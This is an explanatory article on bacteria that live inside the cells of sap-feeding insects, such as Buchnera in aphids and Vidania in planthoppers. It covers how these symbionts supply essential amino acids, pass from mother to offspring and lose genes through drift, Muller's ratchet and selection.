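# Insect endosymbionts that cannot live alone: genome reduction, lost autonomy and survival through dependence

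## Sap-feeding insects and the bacteria in their cells

The pea aphid (*Acyrthosiphon pisum*) is a small, usually green insect that feeds on the sap of peas, beans and related plants. An adult carries several million *Buchnera aphidicola* bacteria inside cells in its abdomen. *Buchnera* is an endosymbiont, an organism that lives inside the body or cells of another, called the host. The bacteria make nutrients that the aphid needs but gets little of from sap, and they live on what the aphid's cells supply. According to *Further evidence that mechanisms of host/symbiont integration are dissimilar*, a study of pea aphid embryos, aphids cannot reproduce without *Buchnera*, and *Buchnera* cannot live outside its host. Biologists call a partner obligate when it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, so both the aphid and *Buchnera* are obligate partners.

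*Buchnera* descends from a free-living bacterium that resembled the gut microbe *Escherichia coli* and entered the ancestor of today's aphids between 160 and 280 million years ago. The lineage has survived since then, but it has lost most of its genes and can now live only inside aphids. It is therefore debatable whether *Buchnera* is still a separate organism living with the aphid or has become part of it.

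More than 10% of insect species depend on bacteria inside their cells for development and survival, according to *Tyrosine pathway regulation is host-mediated in the pea aphid symbiosis*. Many of them belong to the Hemiptera, the order that includes aphids, psyllids, whiteflies, mealybugs, leafhoppers, planthoppers and cicadas, and most of these species live on sap. Some blood feeders also depend on bacteria in their cells. The tsetse fly, for example, gets vitamins from the bacterium *Wigglesworthia*.

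### Why sap is a poor diet

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which living things use twenty standard kinds. Animals can make about half of these from simpler molecules, but they must get the other ten, called essential amino acids, from outside. These are arginine, histidine, isoleucine, leucine, lysine, methionine, phenylalanine, threonine, tryptophan and valine. An insect that eats seeds or other insects gets all ten by digesting protein, but a sap feeder swallows almost no protein.

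Aphids drink phloem sap, which carries sugar from a plant's leaves to the rest of the plant. It is rich in sucrose and has a fair supply of non-essential amino acids, but *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters* describes it as usually having little, if any, of the essential ones. Cicadas and some of their relatives drink xylem sap, which rises from the roots and is even more dilute.

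The aphid's way of life makes the shortage worse. *Host-specific co-evolution likely driven by diet in Buchnera aphidicola* lists what uses up its protein. The aphid sheds its outer skeleton several times as it grows. Its saliva hardens into a protein-rich sheath around the mouthparts, and the aphid abandons this sheath whenever it moves to a new feeding site. It also loses some protein in honeydew, the sugary waste that aphids excrete continuously as they feed. In summer, a female also nourishes her daughters and the granddaughters already developing inside them. She has more sugar than she can use, but a few missing molecules limit how fast she can grow and breed.

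*Buchnera* makes up the aphid's shortfall of essential amino acids by converting non-essential ones. Feng, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Trading amino acids at the aphid–Buchnera symbiotic interface*, studied how these molecules move between the two. Non-essential amino acids pass from the aphid's cell into the bacterium. The bacterium's enzymes use their nitrogen, along with carbon from sugar, to build essential amino acids, which pass back to the aphid.

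A membrane made by the host surrounds each *Buchnera* cell, so everything that enters or leaves the bacterium must cross it. McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues (2024) report in *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* that genes for amino acid transporters have duplicated in some sap-feeding insects, and that the extra copies seem to work specifically in this exchange. The insect also places many amino acid transporters in the surrounding membrane.

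In many insects, no single bacterium makes all ten essential amino acids. Leafhoppers carry two bacteria, *Sulcia*, which makes eight of them, and *Nasuia*, which makes the other two. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* found this division intact in every population it examined. Planthoppers also carry *Sulcia*, but with *Vidania* as its partner. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the ancestral gene sets of these two bacteria and found that *Sulcia* had the pathways for three essential amino acids (leucine, isoleucine and valine) and *Vidania* had those for the other seven. The insect's own genes probably complete some of the pathways. A planthopper with this pair needs both bacteria, and since neither bacterium can live without the insect,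 each also depends on the other.

### Bacteriocytes and the passage from mother to offspring

A bacteriocyte is a specialised insect cell that houses symbiotic bacteria. Bacteriocytes cluster into an organ, the bacteriome, which in aphids lies in the abdomen close to the ovaries. By published estimates, an aphid has sixty to eighty bacteriocytes and a mature aphid carries about 5.6 million *Buchnera* cells, or roughly 70,000 to 90,000 per bacteriocyte. Where an insect has two symbionts, they usually live apart. In the leafhopper *Maiestas dorsalis*, *Sulcia* occupies mainly the outer region of the bacteriome and *Nasuia* the inner region, according to *Distribution, Vertical Transmission, and Cooperative Mechanisms of Obligate Symbiotic Bacteria*.

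The position near the ovaries matters because the bacteria reach new hosts only through them. This passage from mother to offspring is called vertical transmission. In *Maiestas dorsalis*, both bacteria enter the ovary through the epithelial plug, a ring of tissue, and end up inside the developing egg. Aphids lay eggs only after the sexual generation in autumn. Through spring and summer, females reproduce without mating and bear live young. In these females, *Buchnera* cells leave a bacteriocyte and enter the embryo beside it at an early stage, so the young are born with their bacteria. Fathers pass on none, so the *Buchnera* inside a male aphid never reach a new host, even if he has many offspring.

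Vertical transmission ties the bacteria's reproductive success to the insect's. The bacteria in a female that dies young die with her, while a female with eighty daughters passes her bacteria to all eighty.

When one insect species splits into two, its inherited bacteria split as well, so the bacterial family tree comes to match that of the hosts. Michalik and colleagues surveyed 149 planthopper species and found *Vidania* in 87 of them, across 15 of the 19 families sampled and on both sides of the oldest division in the group. The bacterial trees strictly followed the insect tree. The simplest explanation is that *Vidania* was already present in the common ancestor of all planthoppers, about 263 million years ago, and has passed from mother to offspring ever since. The age of the insects therefore gives a minimum age for the bacterium, even without bacterial fossils.

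*Mealybugs nested endosymbiosis* draws the usual distinction between primary endosymbionts, which the host needs and which pass from mother to offspring, and secondary ones, which the host can do without and which sometimes move between unrelated hosts. The bacteria discussed here are primary. But a secondary symbiont can later become indispensable, and some of the obligate symbionts in today's insects arrived fairly recently.

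### Genomes, genes and kilobases

A genome is all of an organism's DNA. DNA consists of two strands, and each chemical letter, or base, on one strand pairs with one on the other, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. A thousand base pairs make a kilobase (kb). A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one product, usually a protein.

The pea aphid's *Buchnera* has a genome of 641 kb. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, and a printed copy made for a museum exhibit filled 130 very large volumes (Zimmer 2013, *And the Genomes Keep Shrinking…*). At the same density, the *Buchnera* genome would fill about a fortieth of one volume. Bacteria pack their genes closely, with roughly one gene per kilobase.

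Most free-living bacteria have genomes of more than 1,000 kb. McCutcheon and colleagues note that bacteria with smaller genomes live almost exclusively in or on other organisms. The smallest genome that researchers have designed for a bacterium able to grow by itself in a rich broth is 531 kb. All but one of the endosymbionts in the table below have genomes far smaller than that, while *Buchnera* genomes can be smaller or larger, depending on the strain.

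| Bacterium | Host | Genome size (kb) | Genes (approximate) | Main product for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* (for comparison) | None needed; common in animal guts | 4,600 | 4,300 | None |
| *Buchnera* | Aphids | 395–671 | 350–600 | Most or all essential amino acids, some vitamins |
| *Carsonella* | Psyllids | 158–166 | 180 | Some essential amino acids |
| *Sulcia* (also called *Karelsulcia*) | Planthoppers, leafhoppers, cicadas and relatives | 138–180 in planthoppers, about 191 in one group of leafhoppers | At least 164 in the ancestor of the planthopper strains | Three to eight essential amino acids, depending on the host |
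| *Tremblaya* | Mealybugs | 139–171 | 120 in the smallest strain | Essential amino acids, in some species jointly with a second bacterium that lives inside it |
| *Nasuia* | Leafhoppers | 106–112 | 137 | Two essential amino acids |
| *Hodgkinia* | Cicadas | 144 in the first strain sequenced | 170 | Two essential amino acids, vitamin B12 |
| *Vidania* | Planthoppers | 50–137 | 62 in one strain, at least 169 in the ancestor | Seven essential amino acids in the ancestor, one in the smallest strains |

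The genome sizes for *Buchnera*, *Carsonella* and *Tremblaya* come from Lu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset*. Those for *Vidania* and the planthopper strains of *Sulcia* come from Michalik and colleagues. The figure for *Hodgkinia* comes from BioNumbers' *Genome size (smallest of endosymbiont bacteria)*, and the gene count for *Nasuia* comes from *Candidatus Nasuia deltocephalinicola* (2013), an entry in the public genome database KEGG.

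Genome size can vary widely among bacteria listed under a single name in the table. Lu and colleagues compared 90 *Buchnera* genomes and found that the smallest, from the aphid *Greenidea ficicola*, was little more than half the size of the largest.

The gene counts are less certain than the genome sizes. These bacteria have evolved so fast that their genes look unlike those of any relative, so standard software misses or mislabels many of them. Tamames, Gil and colleagues (2007), in *The frontier between cell and organelle*, re-examined the 182 predicted genes of *Carsonella* and identified 17 that the original analysis had left unexplained, though only six of these looked functional. They also judged nine previously named genes to be nonfunctional.

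Nobody has grown any of these endosymbionts in culture, so most of their formal names carry the prefix *Candidatus*, which microbiologists use for bacteria they can describe but not cultivate. Almost everything known about them comes from microscopy of the insect's tissues and from sequencing the bacteria's DNA.

### How the small genomes came to light

In the twentieth century, the German zoologist Paul Buchner, for whom *Buchnera* is named, and his student H. J. Müller used microscopes to examine hundreds of species of cicadas, leafhoppers, planthoppers and related insects. Most had more than one kind of symbiont, but one kind, which Müller called the a-symbiont, appeared across the whole group. He proposed that it had infected the common ancestor of all these insects, and that other microbes had later joined or replaced it in different branches. *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of insect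 symbioses, concludes that his hypotheses still hold. The a-symbiont is now called *Sulcia*. *Genome Comparison Reveals Inversions and Alternative Evolutionary History of Nutritional Endosymbionts* identifies the x-symbiont, a second type that Müller and Buchner saw in planthoppers, as *Vidania*.

Shigenobu and colleagues published the first complete genome of an insect endosymbiont, the *Buchnera* of the pea aphid, in 2000. KEGG's *Buchnera aphidicola APS (Acyrthosiphon pisum)* (2000) lists 574 protein-coding genes, against more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. Even this small genome was consistent with the idea that bacterial genomes cannot shrink below some minimum. Researchers who damaged bacterial genes at random had found about 300 that the bacteria could not grow without, and no known endosymbiont had a genome much below 500 or 600 kb.

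*The 160-kilobase genome of the bacterial endosymbiont Carsonella* (Nakabachi, Yamashita and colleagues, October 2006) reported that the *Carsonella* in a psyllid that lives on hackberry trees had a genome of 159,662 base pairs. Earlier work had suggested that a cell might survive with as little as 400 kb, and *Carsonella* had less than half of that. Its genes were short, many of them overlapped, and 97% of its DNA was coding sequence. The same issue of *Science* carried a *Buchnera* genome of about 420 kb from another aphid. Scientific American's *Tiny Genome May Reflect Organelle in the Making* reported that this strain could no longer make tryptophan, and that the Spanish team that sequenced it suspected a second bacterium in the aphid was making it instead.

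In response to the *Carsonella* result, Tamames and colleagues found that the strain lacked the pathways for histidine, phenylalanine and tryptophan, along with many genes for copying DNA and making proteins. They argued that it should count neither as a mutualist nor as a living organism. That conclusion is now harder to defend on gene counts alone, because researchers have since found several bacteria that have survived for a very long time with even smaller genomes.

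In 2009, the smallest known bacterial genome was that of *Hodgkinia*, from a cicada, at 144 kb. Smaller genomes followed from *Tremblaya* in 2011 (139 kb) and *Nasuia* in 2013 (112 kb). The first *Vidania* genome, from a Hawaiian planthopper, was not published until 2018.

The smallest known bacterial genome belongs to *Vidania*. In February 2026, Michalik and colleagues published two *Vidania* genomes of just over 50 and 52 kb, about half the size of the smallest *Nasuia* genome found so far, at about 106 kb. Reference works and popular articles still often name *Carsonella*, which held the record until 2009, or *Nasuia*, which held it until the *Vidania* genomes were published. The record excludes mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of animal and plant cells, which descend from bacteria and in animals usually have much smaller genomes. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several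 distinct lineages within one insect, and some of these carry fewer genes than any *Vidania*, though they appear to survive only by sharing the products of their genes.

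## Genome reduction: why genes are lost and do not return

The ancestors of these endosymbionts had thousands of genes, while living ones have between about 60 and 600. Endosymbionts keep losing genes and gain almost none, whereas free-living bacteria lose genes but also pick up new ones from other bacteria. A gene disappears in several steps, and the bacterium can lose even a beneficial one.

### How a single gene disappears

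A free-living bacterium needs its genes for making the amino acid arginine whenever its surroundings contain none. If a mutation breaks one of these genes, the cell stops growing, so natural selection keeps the working version common. Inside an insect that supplies arginine, a cell with the broken gene grows as well as its neighbours, and selection no longer removes it. This is called relaxed selection. The gene may still work at first, but eventually a mutation disables it and leaves a pseudogene, a stretch of DNA that resembles a gene but yields no working product.

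*Sodalis glossinidius*, a second bacterium found in tsetse flies, is at this stage. It became a symbiont so recently that it still grows in laboratory culture, and its genome is about 4,200 kb long, close to that of *E. coli*. But *Metabolic Networks of Sodalis glossinidius* (Belda, Silva and colleagues, 2012) lists 1,501 pseudogenes beside its 2,431 genes. Belda's team built one computer model of its present metabolism and another of its ancestor's, with the disabled and deleted genes restored, and calculated the fastest growth each could support. With glucose as the only carbon source, the ancestral network supported about as much growth as that of *E. coli*, while the present one supported none.

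The *Sodalis* model stopped growing partly because mutations had disabled four genes for making arginine. Removing arginine from the list of compounds the cell must contain did not restore growth, because *Sodalis* also makes two other necessary compounds from it. The model grew again once the researchers supplied arginine from outside and dropped the requirement for glycogen, a storage carbohydrate that the bacterium can no longer make.

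Another bacterium can also supply nutrients that an endosymbiont no longer makes. *Buchnera* genomes are typically about 600 kb, but *Complex host/symbiont integration of a multi-partner symbiotic system in the eusocial aphid* reports genomes of about 400 kb in several unrelated groups of aphids that also depend on a second symbiont. All of these smaller genomes lack the pathway for making riboflavin (vitamin B2), among others. This pattern fits relaxed selection, but it does not show whether the second bacterium arrived before or after *Buchnera* lost the genes.

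Pseudogenes do not last, because mutations in bacteria delete DNA more often than they insert it. This deletion bias seems to be universal in bacteria, according to Delmotte, Rispe and colleagues (2006), in *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects*. Selection removes most cells with a deletion in a working gene, but deletions in a pseudogene do no harm, so they accumulate. Sabater-Muñoz, Toft and colleagues (2017), in *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects*, give the rate of loss in *Buchnera* as 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ nucleotides per site per year. At that rate, a pseudogene loses half its DNA in about 24 million years.

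A free-living bacterium that has lost a gene may regain it by taking up DNA from another cell. An endosymbiont has little chance of doing so because it lives sealed inside host cells, where it seldom meets bacteria that still have the gene. Most long-established endosymbionts have also lost the genes for taking up foreign DNA and splicing it into their own. Delmotte and colleagues call this a "one-way ticket to genome shrinkage". By contrast, *Horizontal transmission and recombination maintain forever young bacterial symbiont genomes* describes symbionts that still move between hosts and exchange DNA, and whose genomes have not decayed.

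### Few bacteria reach each offspring

Relaxed selection explains why endosymbionts lose genes they no longer need. But they have also lost genes that would still be useful, including many for repairing DNA. In *Dissecting genome reduction and trait loss in insect endosymbionts*, Latorre and Manzano-Marín trace such losses to the way the bacteria pass from mother to offspring.

An adult pea aphid has millions of *Buchnera* cells, but only about 1,800 enter each egg. In other aphids the number ranges from about 850 to more than 8,000. All of the offspring's *Buchnera* descend from these few cells, a narrowing that biologists call a bottleneck. Suppose one in a thousand of the mother's bacteria still has an intact copy of some gene. If bacteria enter the egg at random, the chance that none of them has the intact copy is about 43% when 850 enter and about 17% when 1,800 enter. An aphid lineage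 can therefore lose the intact version in one generation, even if the gene is useful.

Such changes, which come from chance rather than selection, are called genetic drift. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would cause the same amount of change. Researchers have measured this for *Buchnera* by breeding pea aphids that carried two distinguishable strains and tracking the mixture from mother to daughter. They found an effective size of only 10 to 20 within a line of aphids, far below the number of cells that pass to each offspring, possibly because many of the cells entering an embryo are close relatives and so add little variety.

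The host can change the size of the bottleneck by changing how many symbionts it passes to each egg. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* found this change in cicadas whose *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages.

### Illustration 1: one slightly harmful mutation

Suppose that a mutation arises in a single cell and lowers its rate of reproduction by 0.1%. In the usual notation its selection coefficient *s* is −0.001. The chance that the descendants of this cell eventually make up the entire population of *N* cells is approximately

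(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A new neutral mutation, one with no effect on reproduction, has a 1/*N* chance of eventually spreading to all *N* cells in a population, because every cell is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.

| Population size | Chance for a neutral mutation | Chance for the harmful mutation | Harmful relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 111 | 90% |
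| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 240 billion | about 1 in 24 million |

The harmful mutation spreads almost as easily as a neutral one in the population of 100, but selection almost always removes it in the population of 10,000. The larger population produces a hundred times as many new mutations per generation, but this hardly offsets the much lower chance that each one spreads.

As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when the effective population size, *N*, times the size of the selection coefficient, *s*, is below 1. With an effective size of 10 to 20, this includes any mutation that reduces a bacterium's reproduction by less than about 5 to 10%. A mutation that spreads through the bacteria in one line of aphids may still not spread through the species, because selection also acts on the aphids.

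### Illustration 2: Muller's ratchet

Harmful mutations that have become universal are hard to undo in a population that does not exchange genes. If two cells carry different mutations and can recombine their DNA, some of their descendants will have neither mutation. Without recombination, each descendant inherits every mutation of its single parent and sometimes acquires a new one. The American geneticist Hermann Muller compared the process to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

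*Muller's ratchet with compensatory mutations* lists several mathematical treatments of the ratchet, starting with John Haigh's in 1978. In the simplest version, each new cell gains *U* harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers reproduction by a fraction *s*. Mutation and selection balance when the average cell carries *U*/*s* mutations. The number per cell then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events. In a population of *N* cells, the group with the fewest mutations has about *N*e^(−*U*/*s*) members.

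If *U* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.01, values chosen only for illustration, the average cell carries five harmful mutations and about 0.67% of cells carry none. That is about 7 cells in a population of 1,000 and about 67,000 in a population of 10 million.

If only seven cells are free of harmful mutations, chance can easily eliminate that group. In some generation, all seven may fail to leave descendants, or every surviving descendant may pick up a harmful mutation. The best remaining cells then carry one harmful mutation each, and the ratchet has turned once. Chance is very unlikely to eliminate a group of 67,000 mutation-free cells in this way.

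Mild mutations drive the ratchet more than severe ones because selection removes them more slowly. If each mutation reduces fitness by 0.5% instead of 1%, the average cell carries ten mutations, and even a population of 10 million has only about 450 cells without any. *The speed of Muller's ratchet with background selection* (Gordo and Charlesworth, 2001) found that mild mutations can build up much faster when severe ones also occur. Cells with severe mutations leave no lasting descendants, so fewer cells contribute to later generations.

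Further clicks can reduce the population itself, which speeds up the ratchet and may end in extinction. Population geneticists call this mutational meltdown.

### Moran's evidence of accelerated evolution

In 1996 the American evolutionary biologist Nancy Moran tested whether harmful mutations had accumulated in endosymbionts. She used every suitable DNA sequence she could find in the public database GenBank, which covered only a few genes from five groups of endosymbionts. The endosymbionts' genes had changed faster than those of their free-living relatives.

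Moran compared two kinds of change in *Buchnera*'s protein-coding genes to test whether their faster evolution reflected more frequent mutation or weaker selection. DNA specifies each amino acid with a three-letter codon, and several codons can specify the same amino acid. A synonymous change replaces a codon with another for the same amino acid, leaving the protein unchanged. A nonsynonymous change alters the protein and is more often harmful. More frequent mutation should increase both kinds of change, whereas weaker selection should mainly increase nonsynonymous changes. Moran found that the speed-up was concentrated in nonsynonymous changes and attributed it to Muller's ratchet in small asexual populations, together with a bias in mutation.

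Her result also counted against another explanation, that selection had favoured DNA rich in the bases adenine and thymine. Such selection should also have sped up synonymous changes, which can shift the make-up of DNA without damaging proteins.

Moran told Sridhar (2019), in *Revisiting Moran 1996*, that her collaborator Paul Baumann was sceptical of the paper at first because the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* seemed to work perfectly well. She also recalled objections from some population geneticists, who said she had blurred the difference between the ratchet and drift. Drift is any genetic change due to chance, whether or not a population exchanges genes. The ratchet is the irreversible build-up of harmful mutations that drift causes in populations that do not exchange genes.

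One answer to Baumann's doubt is that *Buchnera* makes unusually large amounts of GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly. This would make sense if many of the bacterium's proteins had become unstable. Latorre and Manzano-Marín describe experiments in which extra GroEL saved *E. coli* populations that had declined under repeated bottlenecks.

Later work with many more genes confirmed the acceleration but made it harder to explain. *Genome-Wide Functional Divergence after the Symbiosis of Proteobacteria with Insects* found that nonsynonymous changes accumulated about five times as fast in *Buchnera* as in free-living relatives, and synonymous changes about three times as fast. The faster synonymous change suggests that *Buchnera* also mutates more often, as expected in a lineage that has lost repair genes. Some biologists have argued that a higher mutation rate explains most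 of the acceleration.

Estimates vary widely on how much is left for weaker selection to explain. The fivefold and threefold figures imply that the ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous change is roughly one and a half times that of free-living relatives. Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues compared other pairs of genomes and found that the ratio in a typical *Buchnera* gene was almost six times as high.

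Codon use is further evidence of drift. In *E. coli*, heavily used genes tend to have codons that the cell translates efficiently. Each such codon gives a tiny advantage, so selection can maintain the preference only in a large population. *Evidence for genetic drift in endosymbionts (Buchnera)* found that *Buchnera* had lost almost all of this preference, except in the gene for GroEL. A higher mutation rate alone would not obviously produce that exception.

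Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues also imposed drift on *E. coli* by passing two lines through severe bottlenecks for more than 5,000 generations. The lines accumulated 723 and 1,268 mutations, including 41 and 62 deletions. About 80% of the changes to proteins replaced an amino acid with a chemically different one, the kind of change most likely to do damage. The figure was 57% in populations that went through milder bottlenecks, and only 1 in 12 among mutations that had spread to every member of those populations. The comparison is imperfect because the milder experiment lasted only 561 generations and the severe lines had also acquired mutations in repair genes. But it shows that a bacterium can start to decay in this way without an insect host.

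### Reconstructing the early losses

Most of *Buchnera*'s gene losses happened before the lineages in today's aphids separated. By one estimate, it had already lost more than 1,000 genes. Since then, the lineages that have been compared have lost about one gene every two to three million years, and their remaining genes have stayed in nearly the same order.

Delmotte and colleagues used five genomes to reconstruct the early gene losses: three strains of *Buchnera*, *Wigglesworthia* from a tsetse fly and *Blochmannia* from a carpenter ant. By comparing these with free-living relatives, they inferred that the free-living ancestor had at least 1,983 genes. They then scored each gene by how strongly its *E. coli* counterpart is biased towards efficient codons, a rough guide to how heavily the cell uses the gene.

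The last common ancestor of the five endosymbionts had already lost 123 (78%) of the 158 genes with the lowest scores, but only 22 (13%) of the 166 with the highest. If genes had been lost at random, the two shares would be similar. The lost genes also tended to be those whose proteins vary most among free-living bacteria, which suggests that the exact form of these proteins matters less.

Biologists disagreed about whether endosymbionts lost genes in large blocks or a few at a time. Moran and Alex Mira compared one *Buchnera* genome with its free-living relatives and inferred large deletions, some of which removed many neighbouring genes with unrelated functions. Such deletions would have removed useful genes along with useless ones. Francisco Silva and colleagues instead found many separate losses scattered across the genome.

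The additional genomes supported Silva's account. *Wigglesworthia* and *Blochmannia* had kept 280 genes that all three *Buchnera* strains lacked, many of them inside the apparent blocks. In regions where the gene order had changed, the count of deletions of ten or more genes fell from 36 to 14. Most early deletions now seemed to involve one to six genes.

This second result depends on the assumption that all five bacteria descend from one ancestor that had already lost the genes. Some family trees suggest that *Buchnera* became an endosymbiont independently, in which case it could have lost large blocks of genes separately. Delmotte and colleagues found the link between a gene's importance and its survival in each lineage separately, so that link does not depend on this assumption.

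### The domino hypothesis

The domino hypothesis of gene loss is that losing one gene can lead to the loss of others, because genes often work in groups and the remaining ones can become useless. If an amino acid takes five enzymes to make and the bacterium loses the gene for the third, the other four produce nothing of value. Selection to keep their genes then weakens, and those genes may be lost too.

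In *Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola*, Martínez-Cano, Bor and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on 18 *Buchnera* genomes. They chose genes that help build the outer layers of the *E. coli* cell, because other researchers had already measured the effects of deleting these genes in pairs. Of the 102 genes with clear counterparts in *Buchnera*, 17 were present in every strain and 85 were missing from at least one. The team then searched the *Buchnera* family tree for pairs of genes that had disappeared together more often than expected by chance.

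The 85 genes form 3,570 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about 180 would look linked by chance. The analysis found 356. Of these, 43 remained under a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about a tenth of the results should be false. None of these genes were next to each other in the genome, so a single deletion could not have removed both members of a pair.

The second part of the test used epistasis, the way the effect of one mutation depends on another. If a cell has fitness *w*ᵢ without gene *i* and *w*ⱼ without gene *j*, and the two losses act independently, its fitness without both genes is *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ. Epistasis is the actual fitness without both genes minus this product. For example, if two genes belong to one pathway, losing either might lower fitness from 1 to 0.8. Losing both may also leave it at 0.8, because the first loss already stopped the pathway. The product is 0.64, so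 epistasis is +0.16, and the second loss does no further harm. If two genes can perform each other's function, losing either does no harm but losing both is fatal, so epistasis is −1.

The domino hypothesis predicts that genes lost together tend to have positive epistasis. Martínez-Cano and colleagues found this pattern using measurements from *E. coli* grown in a minimal medium. The odds of positive epistasis were about four times as high for pairs lost together as for other pairs (p ≈ 0.02), but the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 17.7. They found no significant link using measurements from *E. coli* grown in a rich medium. The method also assumes that genes still interact in *Buchnera* as they do in *E. coli*.

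Stronger support comes from *Sodalis* bacteria in lice that eat dove feathers. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* (Boyd, James and colleagues, 2024) compared 34 lineages, most of which had entered these lice independently from very similar ancestors, so the comparison was close to a repeated experiment. Each lineage had either kept all the genes for Nuo, an assembly of 14 proteins that helps the bacterium obtain energy, or lost the use of all of them. Every lineage without Nuo had kept Ndh, a simpler enzyme that can do part of the same job.

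Similarly, all but two lineages had lost one of the two repair genes *mutM* and *mutY*, but none had lost both. In *E. coli*, losing both raises the mutation rate much more than losing either alone. Losing one gene by accident can therefore make another useless or indispensable, depending on how the two work together.

### Selection among insects slows the decay

An unchecked ratchet should eventually drive endosymbionts to extinction, but *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* (Allen, Light and colleagues, 2009) points out that biologists do not see this widely, and suggests that selection slows the ratchet over time. *Accumulation of deleterious mutations in endosymbionts* (Rispe and Moran, 2000) had already extended ratchet theory to selection at two levels, among the bacteria inside an insect and among the insects.

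Within an insect, the bacteria that multiply fastest or happen to enter the eggs leave the most descendants, whether or not they help the host. But an insect whose bacteria serve it poorly has fewer offspring, so those bacteria are passed on less. A mutation that harms the host can therefore spread through all the bacteria in one aphid and still disappear from the species.

*Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance* describes a case where the two levels of selection seem to conflict. Deleting a single base weakens one *Buchnera* gene's response to heat and makes the aphid less tolerant of heat. In cool laboratory cultures, the mutation became universal far more often than its mutation rate could explain, so selection probably favoured it. The mutation also keeps arising in wild aphids but seldom becomes common.

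Selection among insects becomes more effective as the genome shrinks, because the remaining genes are harder to do without. Belda and colleagues calculated the share of metabolic genes whose loss would stop growth almost completely. This share was 17.6% in *E. coli*, 44.5% in *Sodalis* and 73% in the *Buchnera* of the pea aphid. *Buchnera* usually lacks the second way to make a product that *E. coli* often has.

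The formula from the first illustration gives a mutation that reduces reproduction by 0.1% about a 1 in 111 chance of becoming universal in a population of only 100. If the mutation reduces reproduction by 10%, the chance falls to about 1 in 2 billion. In insects, even a small population can therefore keep a gene whose loss would seriously reduce the number of offspring.

How well selection protects a gene also depends on how closely the bacterium's success follows the host's. O'Fallon (2008), in *Population Structure, Levels of Selection, and the Evolution of Intracellular Symbionts*, modelled bacteria that sometimes move between unrelated hosts. When the bacteria moved less often than a critical rate, selection could no longer clear harmful mutations effectively, and fitness declined. The critical rate for each gene depended on how closely its effects on the host and on the bacterium were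 correlated. This may help explain why endosymbionts keep some genes and lose others.

In the louse symbionts, Boyd and colleagues found lower ratios of nonsynonymous to synonymous change in the lineages that had evolved furthest from their free-living relative, which also had the smaller genomes. Stronger selection against harmful changes would produce this pattern. They suggest that early changes may have adapted the bacteria to life in the louse, after which selection mostly preserved what worked. Bacteria with small genomes may also keep more copies of the genome in each cell, which would reduce the effect of bottlenecks. However, selection has not stopped gene loss everywhere. Some strains of *Vidania*, a planthopper symbiont, have lost more than half the genes their common ancestor had.

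### Streamlining in free-living bacteria

Some free-living bacteria also have small genomes, even though their populations are large. *Pelagibacter ubique*, a member of the most abundant group of ocean bacteria that feed on organic matter, has 1,354 protein-coding genes. Some strains of *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, have about 1,700. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano et al., 2015) reviews the leading explanation, called streamlining.

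Under this hypothesis, selection favours the small genome itself. The bacteria live where nutrients are scarce, and copying DNA uses nitrogen and phosphorus. A cell that loses a useless stretch of DNA needs slightly less of both and reproduces slightly faster. In a very large population, selection can act on even this tiny advantage, so cells with the shorter genome replace the others.

The *Pelagibacter* genome is consistent with streamlining. The typical gap between its genes is three bases, and it has no recognisable pseudogenes. *Sodalis*, whose genome is still shrinking, has more than 1,500 pseudogenes. The effects of streamlining and drift are harder to tell apart in the oldest endosymbionts, because deletions have had time to remove their pseudogenes. *Carsonella*'s genome is as compact as streamlining would make it, although drift probably played a much larger part in its history.

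Streamlining is one of several explanations for the small genomes of ocean bacteria. *Prochlorococcus* may have benefited from a high mutation rate when it moved into new habitats, and may then have lost genes that contributed too little for selection to maintain. Free-living bacteria can also lose genes for making substances that their neighbours leak into the water, or for tasks that their neighbours perform for the whole community. *Prochlorococcus*, for example, lacks an enzyme for destroying toxic hydrogen peroxide and relies on other microbes to remove it. This resembles an endosymbiont's reliance on its host, but here losing the gene benefits the cell because it no longer uses resources to make the enzyme.

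### Telling drift from selection

Both drift and selection shaped the genomes of endosymbionts, but researchers disagree over how much each contributed. Selection better explains which genes survived. All the louse symbionts had lost the ability to make amino acids, which feathers supply, and all had kept their genes for helping to make folate and biotin, two B vitamins that the lice need. Chance alone is very unlikely to have produced this result in 34 lineages. Drift better explains the loss of repair genes, the disappearance of efficient codons and the build-up of harmful changes in proteins.

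Population size could help distinguish between the two explanations. If selection favours small genomes, genomes should shrink most readily in large populations, where selection is most effective. If drift drives the loss of useful genes, those losses should be most common in small populations and where few bacteria pass to each offspring. Comparing aphids that pass on 850 *Buchnera* cells with those that pass on 8,000 could test these predictions, if the comparison accounted for aphid population size, diet and the age of each partnership.

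A more direct test is to delete a piece of DNA and see whether the cell grows better. In *Salmonella*, a free-living relative of *Buchnera*, several such deletions increased growth. *Buchnera* cannot be tested this way because it does not grow outside aphids, but researchers can let two strains compete inside an aphid. In pea aphids that carried two strains, one strain sometimes had an advantage of up to 50% per aphid generation, enough to prevail over drift even at an effective population size of 10 to 20. In one case, a new mutant spread rapidly inside the aphids with no detectable effect on them.

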